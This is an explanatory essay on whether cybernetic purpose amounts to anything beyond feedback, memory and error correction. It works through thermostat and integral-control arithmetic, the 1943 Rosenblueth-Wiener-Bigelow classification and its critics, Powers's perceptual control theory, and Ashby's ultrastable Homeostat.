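# Does the cybernetic notion of purpose add anything to goal-directedness, memory and error correction?

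## The question and the vocabulary it needs

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, included a theory of purpose from the start. Gaian Systems' *Organism and Artifact* recounts that in 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed a single behavioural analysis for machines and organisms. They equated the purposeful behaviour they called teleological with control by negative feedback, in which the measured gap between a system's present state and a target drives action that shrinks the gap.

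The idea is attractive because purposes had looked like causes in the future. A bird gathers twigs for a nest that does not exist yet, and in physics a future nest cannot cause what the bird does now. A feedback loop avoids this problem because the target, the measurement and the difference between them all exist in the present. Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, call this explanation probably the most important innovation of cybernetics.

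The dispute is over whether purpose is anything more than goal-directedness, memory and error correction combined. One side holds that it is not. Goal-directedness is the tendency to reach or keep a certain state from many starting points and despite disturbances. Memory is any internal state through which past inputs affect present action. Feedback provides the error correction. In a similar spirit, *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor, roughly a state that a system's dynamics carry it toward and that it can hold only while energy flows through it. This definition does not involve a designer, vital force or conscious intention.

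The other side holds that a purpose also needs a norm, meaning a standard by which a state or an act counts as right or wrong and which the system can violate. The norm must belong to the system itself and not only to its designer, user or observer, a property called internal normativity. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, put normativity at the centre of goal-directedness. Their leading example is blood clotting, which ought to happen at a wound but not in an uninjured artery, and which can go wrong by starting late or stopping early. For them, this "ought" concerns only how well or badly a living thing gets on in its environment, and does not depend on consciousness, intention or value judgements.

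Both sides can accept the same engineering, so the engineering is the place to start.

### A thermostat, part by part

A sensor measures the temperature of a room. A dial holds the setpoint, the temperature the resident has chosen. A comparator subtracts the measurement from the setpoint, and the result is the error signal. The controller turns that signal into a command to the heater, the heater warms the room, and the sensor measures the room again. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, describes the circle in general terms: an action has an effect, the mechanism works out a correction from the distance between that effect and a goal fixed in advance, and the corrected action has a new effect. ("Thermostat" can mean the box on the wall or the whole circuit of box, heater and room. The box alone regulates nothing.)

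Many household thermostats just switch the heater on and off. The arithmetic is easier with a heater that can run at any level and a controller that sets its output in proportion to the error. Let the room lose 1 unit of heat an hour for every degree by which it is warmer than the outdoors, and let the heater supply 4 units an hour for every degree of error. That 4 is the controller's gain. It is 5 °C outside and the dial stands at 20 °C. The room temperature T stops changing when heat in equals heat out:

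4 × (20 − T) = 1 × (T − 5)

which gives T = (1 × 5 + 4 × 20) / 5 = 17 °C. The room settles three degrees short.

The system is working normally at 17 °C, where the heater supplies 12 units and the room loses 12 units. If the error fell to zero, the heater would shut off and the room would cool, so this controller can keep heating the room only while some error remains. The remaining error is the 15 degrees between outdoors and setpoint, divided by one plus the gain around the loop: 15 / (1 + 4) = 3. A gain of 14 would cut it to one degree and a gain of 29 to half a degree, but no finite gain removes it. High gain can also make a system unstable. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) simulate a more sluggish process whose response oscillates more as the gain rises and becomes unstable at a gain of 8.

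Without the feedback loop, and with the heater running at a constant 12 units, the room is still at 17 °C, but if the outdoor temperature drops by ten degrees, the room drops by ten degrees too. With the loop, the room drops by only two degrees, to 15 °C, even though the system has no outdoor thermometer. Gary Cziko makes the same observation about a car's cruise control in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of his book *The Things We Do*. The cruise control senses only the car's speed, not the hill, headwind or trailer that affects it.

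### What memory adds

An engineer could remove the three-degree error manually by setting the heater to supply a constant extra 15 units, the amount the room loses at 20 °C. The textbook chapter *PID Control* calls such a term a bias or reset, and operators of early controllers did adjust it by hand. But the room's heat loss changes with the weather, so 15 units is right only for one day's conditions.

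Integral action makes the adjustment automatically. The controller keeps a running total of the error and supplies heat in proportion to that total, on top of its response to the present error. While the room is below 20 °C, the total grows and the heater's output rises; above 20 °C, the total shrinks. If the room settled with some error left over, the total would keep growing and the heater's output would keep rising, so the room would not have settled. The loop can therefore settle only at zero error. Åström and Murray give a form of this argument that does not assume a linear process.

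| Controller | Room, 5 °C outdoors | Room, −5 °C outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional only | 17 °C | 15 °C |
| Proportional, plus a fixed 15 units | 20 °C | 18 °C |
| Proportional plus integral | 20 °C | 20 °C |

In the bottom row, the room is at 20 °C and the error signal is zero on both days, yet the heater supplies 15 units on the milder day and 25 on the colder one. The difference comes from the stored total of past error. This total is memory in the sense defined above, but of a very limited kind. It is a single number, so three degrees of error for five hours adds the same amount as five degrees for three hours.

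This combination is also common. Åström and Murray cite a survey of controllers on more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, in which 94.4% were of this proportional-plus-integral type. Biologists call feedback with integral action perfect adaptation, and several hormones can interact to produce the same combination in a body. If purpose is goal-directedness plus memory plus error correction, a decent heating system has some purpose, and purpose is neither rare nor mysterious.

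### Three things called error

So far "error" has meant the setpoint minus the measured value, but in ordinary speech it means more than that. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama hold that any teleological explanation must allow for error. They speak of a trait that is not working properly, of faulty behaviour and of someone who is mistaken, none of which is obviously a difference between two numbers.

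For the thermostat, we need to distinguish only three meanings of "error". The simplest is a nonzero error signal, a physical quantity inside the controller that need not indicate a fault. The proportional controller has a three-degree error signal all winter and still works exactly as its maker intended.

Failure to reach a goal is a separate matter, and it can happen even when every part meets its specification. If the integral controller's heater can supply at most 10 units, the room can get no warmer than 15 °C on the 5 °C day. The running total keeps growing, which engineers call windup, but the room stays below its target temperature.

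Malfunction is the failure of a part or system to do what it is supposed to do, as distinct from merely doing something else. If the heater burns out on a day when it is 20 °C outdoors, the room stays at 20 °C and the error signal is zero, so the goal is met even though the heater is broken.

So error signals, failure and malfunction are distinct even in a heating system, and a thermostat with a faulty sensor would separate them further. The dispute is over whether failure and malfunction nevertheless reduce to facts about error signals. A decent reductive proposal defines failure as an error signal that stays large for a long time, and malfunction as a change in a part that would make error signals larger or longer-lasting under the loop's normal operating conditions. The dead heater counts as a malfunction because the error would grow on any cold day. These definitions use only measurements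 and counterfactuals, without referring to what a part is supposed to do.

Opponents will question the words "large", "long" and "normally". The resident may consider 17 °C a failure, but nothing in the loop determines how close is close enough. The heater's rule does not determine the setpoint either, because 4 × (20 − T) equals 12 + 4 × (17 − T). The same output therefore fits a setpoint of 20 °C missed by three degrees or a setpoint of 17 °C hit exactly. In a real thermostat the dial and the comparator show which setpoint is right, because someone can open the box and find the signal that stands for 20. Few organisms have a signal so easy to find, so the reductive side needs another way to identify their target before it can say what the error signal is.

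### What a standard of the system's own would have to do

If error signals are not enough, the missing standard would have to meet the four requirements below. These come from this report's analysis of the dispute, not from any one author, and someone could reasonably reject one or more of them.

It would have to sort states into right and wrong. A setpoint does at least that. A marble in a bowl is a more doubtful case. It rolls back to the bottom when pushed, but calling the rim the wrong place for it seems to add nothing. Heylighen and Joslyn, on Principia Cybernetica Web, distinguish a stable system, which returns to its equilibrium without doing any work, from a goal-directed system, which must intervene to hold a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. That separates thermostats from marbles, but it is a difference in how a system holds a state, and more argument is needed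 to show that the other states are wrong.

The standard would also have to belong to the system. A person normally supplies the setpoint in an engineered loop, but Cziko points out that a driver's target speed comes from somewhere inside the driver's brain. A passenger can ask for 65 miles an hour but cannot set the target directly. Being stored inside the system is not enough, though, because a programmable thermostat holds its schedule inside its own case and the schedule is still the householder's. This debate has long contrasted artifacts, whose purposes come from outside, with organisms, whose purposes seem to be their own. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that cybernetics and evolutionary biology both modelled purpose on artifacts and so cast doubt on this contrast.

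The standard must also be able to differ from what the system does, or nothing could ever violate it. Defining a goal as an attractor seems to fail this requirement. The proportional room comes to rest at 17 °C. If its goal is the state where it comes to rest, it has reached its goal, and the three-degree shortfall no longer counts as an error. Heylighen can reply that a push away from the attractor still counts as a deviation. That is true, but then a system can be off target only while it is returning to the attractor, and can never settle in the wrong place.

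Finally, a violation would have to matter to the system, and a cold room does not matter to a thermostat. The philosopher Hans Jonas made this complaint as early as 1952. Sachs (2022), in *Naturalized Teleology*, takes Jonas's main point to be that cybernetics has no concept of need, concern or interest. "Matter" might mean that the system feels something, or only that its continued existence depends on the outcome. Barandiaran and Rama need only the second, weaker meaning when they say that the heart's function is to pump blood because the rest of the body relies on the pumping to maintain itself.

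An ordinary setpoint sorts states into those that meet it and those that don't, and behaviour can fail to match it, as when the dial is set to 20 °C and the room is at 17 °C. The thermostat has difficulty meeting two other requirements, that the standard be its own (ownership) and that meeting the standard matter to it (mattering). The case for internal normativity rests mostly on these two.

### What would count as adding something

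A standard could meet all four requirements and still add nothing. Biologists are having much the same argument about "agency", the supposed capacity of all organisms for goal-directed, self-determining activity. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports the complaint that calling organisms agents only redescribes what was already known. DiFrisco and Gawne go further in *Biological agency: a concept without a research program*. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball objects that their target is very broad, though he agrees that the boldest claims for agency would need strong proof.

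Internal normativity should be treated the same way. It could add something in two ways: by explaining or predicting what goal-directedness, memory and error correction cannot, or by leading an engineer to build or test something differently. The first is close to the explanatory indispensability that Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, asks of accounts of agency.

Hill and colleagues claim an explanatory success. Platelets begin a clot when they meet a short amino acid sequence that injury exposes. A very different sequence might trigger clotting just as well, while a slightly different one might cause a fatal delay. They argue that a purely physical description of how the sequences differ does not yield this contrast. That is right about the sequences taken alone. But a reductive account can also describe the bleeding, including how fast it goes and whether the animal survives,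 and it is much less clear that this larger description leaves out the contrast.

In the practical test, a design choice or test procedure counts in favour of internal normativity only if it depends on the standard being the system's own. An engineer who adds integral action because 17 °C is not good enough is acting on a standard, but it is the resident's, so that choice does not count.

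## The view that purpose is nothing more than feedback

On the reductive view, a complete description of a system's feedback loop is also a complete description of its purpose. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) made the case for this view. The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it left Wiener thinking of purposeful systems as ones that act to reduce the difference between an actual and an intended state.

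### The 1943 classification

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" treats whatever it studies as a closed box. It considers the object's output (the changes it produces in its surroundings) and its input (the outside events that modify it), and leaves out its materials and internal structure. It defines "behaviour" as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. That definition covers nearly everything, so the paper narrows it through a series of divisions.

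Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy in its output, and passive otherwise. A thrown stone behaves passively, and so does a soaring bird, which only controls energy that stays in the air around it.

Rosenblueth and colleagues call active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and random if not. They define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. They use this definition to reject the common claim that all machines are purposeful. A clock's designer had a purpose, but the clock's movement is not directed to any particular final condition. A gun's owner can use it for a purpose but can also fire it at random, so reaching a target is not part of how the gun works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism has a goal in this sense, and they call such machines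 "intrinsically purposeful".

Purposeful behaviour is teleological if negative feedback controls it, which for these authors means that signals from the goal correct the action while it is under way. The torpedo qualifies. A frog snapping at a fly does not, because the strike is over before news from the eye could reach the muscles. (They also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which looks inconsistent with the frog. Presumably the frog's signals came earlier, when it saw the fly, since they ask only for signals "at some time".)

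Feedback behaviour may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, while a cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a higher order of prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that rats and dogs probably cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this might account for part of the gap between humans and other mammals.

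The paper's best evidence is medical. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement, shows no obvious disturbance at rest. But when he tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, until the water spills. A light-seeking machine with badly damped feedback misses its target in much the same way.

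Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose the hand is 8 millimetres off course, and each correction is a fixed multiple of the last error. If the multiple is one half, the errors run 8, 4, 2, 1. If it is two and a half, they run 8, −12, 18, −27. The goal and the muscles could be the same in both cases. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest, based on the resemblance between patient and machine, that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

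The reductive view depends on results like this one, in which a fact about the feedback loop explains why the patient fails to achieve his purpose. An opponent can object that the loop explains the swinging but not why it counts as a failure. The reductionist's answer is that it is a failure because the patient was trying to drink, which the reductionist takes to be another fact about his nervous system.

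The rest of the case concerns the burden of proof. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow blame teleology's bad reputation chiefly on the old idea of future causes, and without that idea a purposeful system can be as deterministic as any other. They found differences between machines and organisms, such as metal in place of protein, but none that seemed to require a separate method of study. They wanted to keep the word "purpose" and define it properly. Simon (1976), in *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*, reports that most later writers on the problem tried to show that science could replace teleological words with non-teleological ones.

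### Intrinsic purposes and interpreted ones

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) is ambiguous about whether a purpose is really in the system. It calls the torpedo intrinsically purposeful and the purpose of a voluntary act a "physiological fact". When we decide to drink, it argues, we select the purpose and not the muscle contractions, whereas an experimenter who stimulates the motor cortex produces the movement without the purpose. Yet its stated definition requires only that the behaviour can be interpreted as goal-directed, and it concedes that this is vague enough to be "operationally largely meaningless".

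Negative feedback was meant to supply the missing precision, but it still depends on interpretation, because "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines the error as the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". This hardly matters for a torpedo chasing a ship, but it matters a lot for the room that settles at 17 °C, because the room's behaviour fits two different setpoints and the closed-box method doesn't allow anyone to check the dial.

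### Taylor's objections and the car

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that the definitions admit too much. If behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, then a motionless object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. This part of the objection is easy to answer, because the next division excludes objects that supply no energy, such as a motionless rock.

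The same worry about goals is harder to dismiss. A wound-up clock runs on its own stored energy until it stops with its hands at, say, ten past four. That is a final condition, and the hands stand in a definite spatial relation to the dial. The 1943 definition rules this out as the clock's goal only because nobody would think to interpret it as one.

Taylor also objected that a purpose can aim at something that does not exist. Alchemists purposely searched for the philosopher's stone, but there was no stone to be correlated with them or to send them signals.

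Rosenblueth and Wiener answered him the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that he seemed to object to nearly everything in their earlier paper. Cziko opens *The Engineering of Purpose*, another chapter of his book, with their best-known example, in which a car follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener ask what important difference it makes to our analysis whether a person or a set of sensors and mechanical controls steers the car. If the man dodges left, the car turns left in either case, and an observer who knows the goal can predict the turn without knowing who or what is steering.

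This is a good argument against the view that purposeful behaviour must look different when a mind produces it. It helps less in deciding what the goal is. The car's behaviour so far may fit running the man down and staying three metres behind him equally well. We could ask a human driver which goal they have.

In a rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply had removed some difficulties, but he still doubted that anyone can identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. He also offered his own analysis in terms of desire and belief, taking both in a broad sense. In this sense, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold, even if he never thought about the chair. Taylor added that the cybernetic thesis was older than its proponents supposed, since R. B. Perry had published a virtually identical one in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam-engine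 governor as examples.

### The empty mousehole

Israel Scheffler, another philosopher, developed the objection about nonexistent goals later in the decade, in "Thoughts on Teleology". A cat crouching at an empty mousehole, waiting for a mouse, is acting just as purposefully as it would if there were a mouse inside. But the 1943 account requires signals from the goal to direct the behaviour at some time, and there is no mouse to send them.

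Besides the missing signals, there is no error for the cat to correct. An error is a difference between two things, and without a mouse there is no distance from cat to mouse. By the 1943 definition, then, the cat's behaviour is not teleological.

The car has the same difficulty if the man slips through a doorway and leaves the street empty. A human driver may keep hunting for him. Whether the automatic car does so depends on whether something inside it still represents him.

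One could reply that the cat has met mice before. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* gives this kind of reply about a search for misplaced car keys, which it says is guided by past experience rather than by a future event. That seems right, but it changes the account, because past mice can affect what the cat does now only through a trace they left in it. The cat's present situation then has to match that trace, and no signal from an actual mouse is necessary.

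### Putting the target inside

Early cybernetics explained little about such inner targets. Cziko remarks in *The Things We Do* that it lacked a clear account of how a system represents a purpose or where the purpose comes from. In the index of Wiener's *Cybernetics*, "purpose" appears only as part of "purpose tremor", a pathological condition. William Powers, who developed perceptual control theory, wrote in 1978 that the existing arguments about inner purposes, including his own, were all qualitative and had not settled the issue.

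In Powers's theory, the setpoint is a signal inside the organism, and the organism controls its own perception. *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* (Yin, 2013) restates the theory using more general names for the parts of the thermostat's loop. The sensor becomes an input function, which produces a perceptual signal. The setpoint becomes a reference signal, which specifies what that perception should be, and the heater and its controls become an output function. The input function, comparator and output function are all inside the control system, and only the path from action back to perception runs through the environment.

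Yin's own example is holding an umbrella steady in the wind. Let *p* be the perceived tilt, *r* the reference, *d* the push of the wind, *o* the push of the arm and *G* the gain. Then

*p* = *o* + *d* and *o* = *G*(*r* − *p*), so *p* = (*Gr* + *d*) / (1 + *G*)

With *r* at 0 (no tilt), a gain of 99 and a wind of 10 units, the perceived tilt is 0.1 and the arm pushes back with 9.9. This loop senses only the tilt, as a cruise control senses only speed. But someone who recorded only the wind and the arm muscles would find an almost perfect correlation, and might conclude that the nervous system converts wind into muscle contraction. The correlation disappears if the person stops controlling the umbrella.

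Yin thinks that cybernetics encouraged the confusion. He argues that Wiener put the comparator in the environment, so that the organism just receives an error and turns it into a response, and he calls this "Wiener's error". Yin finds the same mistake in a textbook account of a fly turning along with a rotating striped cylinder that surrounds it. The textbook treats the slip between fly and cylinder as the error signal. Yin argues that the slip is the fly's perceptual input, which its brain compares with a reference of zero. The input and the error then differ only in sign, which may be why the mistake is so easy to make. Byte (1979), a computing magazine, had already published the complaint that people kept forcing control theory into existing patterns of thought.

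The charge is a little unfair to "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), which does not specify where the comparison takes place. But its phrase "signals from the goal" does suggest that one of the two things compared is outside the animal, and the empty mousehole is a problem for that idea because there is no mouse to send signals. The problem goes away if the comparator is in the cat's brain. A reference signal then specifies a perceived mouse, the perceptual signal registers none, and both signals are present in the cat. The difference between them is a real error, and the cat keeps waiting because that error persists.

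Reference signals mostly come from other control systems. A higher system acts by changing the reference of a lower one, which in effect sets what the lower system is to sense rather than what it is to do. This resembles the 1943 remark that we select a purpose and not a movement, but the theory also gives the purpose a physical location. Yin identifies the signal for some variables. In the case of blood pressure, receptors in the carotid arteries sense the pressure, and the built-in firing rate of certain brainstem neurons serves as the reference. Marken's *Doing Research on Purpose* bases a whole science of purpose on a hierarchy of such loops.

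### How much the repair answers

Scheffler's cat no longer counts against the feedback view, and neither does much of Taylor's objection that the view is too broad. A motionless rock and a clock that runs down at ten past four contain no comparator, so they don't count as purposeful. The thermostat and the torpedo still do, but a reductionist should be happy to accept that.

The repair also makes the goal less dependent on an interpreter. The comparator only subtracts one signal from another, but the wiring determines which of them is the reference. The loop's own action changes the perceptual signal through the environment and does not change the reference in that way. An experimenter can also test a guess about what the system controls from outside, by disturbing that variable and seeing whether the system cancels the disturbance. If the car is controlling a three-metre gap, it will slow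 down when the man does. The experimenter doesn't have to attribute human purposes to the car to run this test.

The repair no longer treats the system as a closed box. Rosenblueth and colleagues could treat machines and organisms uniformly because they left out internal structure, whereas Powers's purposes are part of that structure. On Powers's account, two cars could make identical turns and differ in purpose, because one has a comparator and the other is replaying a recorded route that happens to match the man's. That is probably the right verdict, but it means that the 1950 car example cannot show what it was meant to show.

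Nonexistent goals also remain a difficulty for Powers's theory. If the cat controls a perception, then a clockwork mouse that produces the same perception satisfies the reference completely. The loop registers no error, although we would ordinarily say that the cat wanted a mouse and got the wrong thing. The alchemist is a harder case because nobody has perceived the philosopher's stone, so past experience can't have supplied the reference ready-made. Perhaps higher systems can assemble one from familiar perceptions, such as a red powder and lead turning to gold. Someone who writes a will wants her grandchildren to have the house after her death, which is something she will never perceive. The theory can say that she controls her present perception of a valid will, but it is doubtful whether that was all she wanted.

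In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau allows that accounts in the cybernetic tradition can, with suitable modifications, handle a wide variety of criticisms, including some from Taylor's and Scheffler's papers. He rejects the accounts for other reasons, but a missing goal object does not seem to refute the feedback view.

On ownership of the setpoint, Yin calls internal reference signals the chief difference between organisms and existing man-made control systems. In terms of feedback alone, the difference is whether the chain of higher systems leads outside, as the thermostat's leads to the resident, or stays inside, as the cat's does. If we draw the boundary around the resident and thermostat together, the pair also has an internal setpoint.

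Yin goes further than this, because he thinks all of an organism's control systems ultimately serve its essential variables, Ashby's term for quantities that must stay within limits for the organism to survive. But the definition of feedback doesn't include survival, so a strict reductionist would have to leave survival out and treat the highest references as facts about how the organism happens to work. (Powers himself had a further theory, of how organisms reorganise their control systems.)

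### Purpose, care and norms as one thing

Gordon Worley defends the reductive view in its broadest form in a forum essay of May 2021, *The Purpose of Purpose*. He groups purpose, care, concern, meaning and norms together and identifies them all with feedback optimising for a target. He distinguishes purposes from goals because a person can reach the goal of living to 100, but can care about staying alive for as long as she lives. In an earlier post, *The Teleological Mechanism*, he went through the 1943 divisions and concluded that systems with active, purposeful and teleological behaviour "care", because they use their own power to bring the world into the state they are aiming for. Jonas made nearly the opposite claim when he complained that cybernetics has no concept of concern.

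Worley supports this view by arguing that we can always find feedback where something looks purposeful, though sometimes we have to look at the process that produced it. A spoon contains no feedback loop, but it was made by a person shaping matter to serve some purpose. A machine-learning model that runs without feedback was trained with it. He even includes fundamental physics, because its interactions keep the universe from flying apart.

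The spoon example shows that feedback can give rise to purposeful things, but not that purpose and feedback are identical. If they are identical, the purpose belongs to the maker and the spoon has none, which Worley could accept. The physics example is a more serious problem for the view, because if anything that holds together counts as purposeful, the concept can no longer be used to distinguish the torpedo from the gun.

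Worley's physical criterion for purpose also depends on interpretation. In *The Teleological Mechanism*, Worley proposes replacing "may be interpreted" with a reduction of entropy (roughly, disorder) within the system and its outputs. A commenter objected that no clear line separates a living system from its environment. Worley agreed that someone has to draw the boundary and added that telos, his other word for purpose, determines where it goes. This is circular, because the criterion can't identify a purpose until the boundary has been drawn.

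Norms are the hardest case for the reductive view. He describes people who have "lost their purpose" as dysregulated or malfunctioning feedback loops. But a loop with far too much gain still operates, so calling it malfunctioning requires a standard that it fails to meet. A higher loop can supply that standard, as when the cerebellar patient's swinging hand counts as a failure because he wants to drink. The highest loop has no loop above it to supply one. A consistent reductionist can accept this and hold that norms are just targets, with no further standard for the highest target. But suppose that an animal's brainstem neurons come to fire at a rate that keeps its blood pressure dangerously high. The pressure matches the reference, so the error signal is zero. We would want to say that the reference itself is wrong, but nothing in that loop makes it wrong.

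## How control theory explains systems that change their own targets

A feedback system can change its own target if a second loop responds to the first loop's results and adjusts its settings. Cybernetics had a theory of such systems, and a working machine, by the early 1950s. Critics often generalize from cases like the blood-pressure loop to argue that feedback machines cannot judge or revise their own aims. This is true of a thermostat, which corrects the room's temperature but cannot change its own setting, though it is not true of feedback systems in general.

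### A slow loop that adjusts a fast one

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) set out to explain how a nervous system that works mechanically can learn to behave better. His standard example was a kitten meeting a fire for the first time. The kitten may sniff at the fire, stalk it or walk almost into it. An experienced cat sits where its skin is neither too hot nor too cold and moves when the fire flares up or dies down.

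We need a standard to say that the cat's behaviour is better than the kitten's. Ashby calls behaviour adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within physiological limits. He rejects defining it as a correct response to a stimulus, because "correct" would then mean only what the experimenter thinks the animal ought to do. A man soon dies if his systolic blood pressure, an essential variable, drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one is trivial. An experimenter can find the essential variables by displacing one quantity after another. Some displacements fade away, while others grow until the animal changes drastically, for example by dying.

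The kitten's learning involves two loops. The fast loop runs through the kitten's surroundings. The fire warms its skin, the kitten moves, and its skin temperature changes. How the kitten moves at a given temperature depends on parameters in its nervous system. The slow loop runs from the essential variables to those parameters. When an essential variable gets near its limit, a parameter jumps to a new value, more or less at random, and the kitten behaves differently. If the new behaviour also drives the variable toward the limit, the parameter jumps again. The jumps stop once the fast loop keeps the variable within bounds.

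Ashby calls a system built like this ultrastable, and Di Paolo (2006) describes it in lecture slides as double feedback. The slow loop only has to keep changing the parameter values while things go badly, and it contains no information about which values are good.

### A small case with one variable

Let x be an essential variable with a limit at 1 in either direction, and let it change at the rate

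x′ = ax

If *a* is negative, x shrinks back toward zero after a small push. If *a* is positive, x grows. With *a* at 0.5, x takes about 4.6 units of time to grow from 0.1 to the limit of 1. The slow loop picks a new random value for *a* whenever |x| exceeds that limit.

Suppose that one available setting in five is negative. Let E be the expected number of draws needed to find one. The system always makes at least one draw, and four times in five that draw leaves it where it started, so

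E = 1 + (4/5)E, which gives E = 5

More generally, the expected number of draws is one divided by the chance of success on each draw. Runs vary a lot, and about 11% still have no stable setting after ten draws. The rule also needs a pause after each draw, because x is still beyond the limit and even a good setting takes time to bring it back. Ashby points out that the rule will discard good settings if the pause is too short, and let a bad one do serious damage if the pause is too long.

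In this example the slow loop changes how the system reacts, but its target stays at zero. The same rule can also revise a target. If x′ = r − x, then x settles at the reference, r. A reference of 3 carries x past the limit, so the slow loop draws new values of r until one falls between −1 and 1. Suppose an animal's brainstem neurons jumped to new firing rates whenever its blood pressure became dangerous, and stopped jumping when the pressure was safe. The animal would be revising its own target in the same way.

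### The Homeostat

Ashby built a machine, the Homeostat, to test the reasoning. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit produced a current proportional to its magnet's distance from the centre. The current passed through coils in all four units, turning their magnets. Under some settings of these connections, all four magnets returned to the centre after a push, but under others they swung outward faster and faster.

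Besides this fast loop, each unit had a slow loop that used a stepping switch with 25 positions. Ashby took the electrical values for the positions from a published table of random numbers. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and the switch moved one position every two or three seconds until the magnet came back. Four switches give 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations of settings.

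Ashby's main test was to reverse a connection. He began with a single unit that corrected any push he gave it, then reversed the polarity so that its output drove the magnet outward. The magnet ran past the 45-degree mark, the switch moved one step, and the new setting happened to work. When he reversed the polarity again, three settings failed and the fourth worked. With two units, he reversed the first one's influence on the second by hand. The switch then compensated by reversing the second one's influence on the first.

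He also tried complications he had not thought of while building the machine. In one, he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. This made the system unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached a setting that worked with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the new setting had depended on it.

Ashby compares the Homeostat with an automatic pilot. If someone connects an ordinary autopilot to the ailerons backwards, it increases every roll until the plane is lost. A Homeostat with a gyroscope would roll the plane the wrong way only until its switches reached a suitable setting. (This assumes that the plane survives the search. Ashby admits that the method is useless where a single bad trial is fatal, and he adds that traps and poisons defeat animals for the same reason.)

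These results answer the simple form of the complaint, because the Homeostat replaced a behavior that had stopped working with one its builder had not chosen. But he did choose the 45-degree limit. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* says that one may interpret the machine's essential values as a goal or ideal, so the slow loop raises the same problem of interpretation as the 1943 definition.

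The evidence from living things is weaker. Ashby relies on Herbert Jennings's observations of *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives attached in a tube. When Jennings sent a cloud of carmine grains at one, it first bent aside, then briefly reversed the current it makes with its cilia, contracted into its tube, and eventually broke loose and swam away. It kept changing its reaction until one got rid of the grains, as an ultrastable system would. But *Stentor* usually went through its reactions in the same order, which looks more like an inherited routine than a random search. Ashby also concedes that he had almost no direct evidence of suitable parameter jumps in organisms.

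### Why the search takes too long, and how to shorten it

Random search works for one variable with a one-in-five chance of success because it takes only five draws on average. If two such variables must succeed on the same draw, the expected number is 25. For ten variables it is 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, which would take most of a year at the Homeostat's pace. A brain has billions of cells. Ashby accepts that if we were large Homeostats, waiting for one setting that gave us all our adult skills at once, we would wait for ever.

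He argues that the parts must be able to succeed separately. He takes a thousand variables, each with an even chance of becoming stable in any second, and compares three arrangements.

| How the thousand variables become stable | Average time |
|---|---|
| All in the same second | about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another, each keeping its success | 2,000 seconds, about 33 minutes |
| All searching at once, each keeping its success | about 11 seconds until the last one succeeds |

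(The book prints about 8 minutes for the second row, which does not follow from its own formula. For the last row it gives only a rough estimate based on a single variable. Neither point affects the contrast.)

Crystals form for the same reason. A visible crystal contains billions of molecules and would never appear if they all had to be in the right place at once. But a single molecule can join one that has already started to form. Ashby also cites an experiment on a sea anemone, which at first swallowed both meat and filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten trials on one side of its mouth, that side began rejecting the paper. The other side still accepted it and had to learn separately.

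Separate parts also keep what they have learned. A Homeostat that adapts to one environment and then to another usually loses its first adaptation, whereas a child who learns two times three does not forget two times two. But completely unconnected parts cannot coordinate anything. A learner driver whose car veers toward the pavement when changing gear has to make gear changes and steering independent, while still using both to drive. Ashby therefore looks for systems whose parts are partly and temporarily independent. This is a reasonable approach, though the arithmetic in the table applies only to the extreme cases.

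### Higher loops and reorganisation

The Homeostat finds new settings by blind search. Everyday revision of targets is often more orderly, and the hierarchy of control loops in Powers's theory explains it without any search. Suppose a driver has 20 miles to go and 30 minutes to get there. A loop that controls arrival time sets a reference of 40 miles an hour for the loop that controls speed, which sets a reference for pressure on the pedal. After a six-minute hold-up, 24 minutes are left and the speed reference rises to 50. The driver has revised a target for a reason, but the whole process consists of one loop's output serving as another loop's reference.

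In *Living Control Systems*, a collection of his papers, Powers presents the hierarchy as part of a general theory of behaviour. Richard Marken explains in a foreword that a control system can in principle do anything it can perceive, so loops that control more complex perceptions can produce more complex behaviour. On this account, writing a poem and tensing a muscle are both control, but differ in what the person controls.

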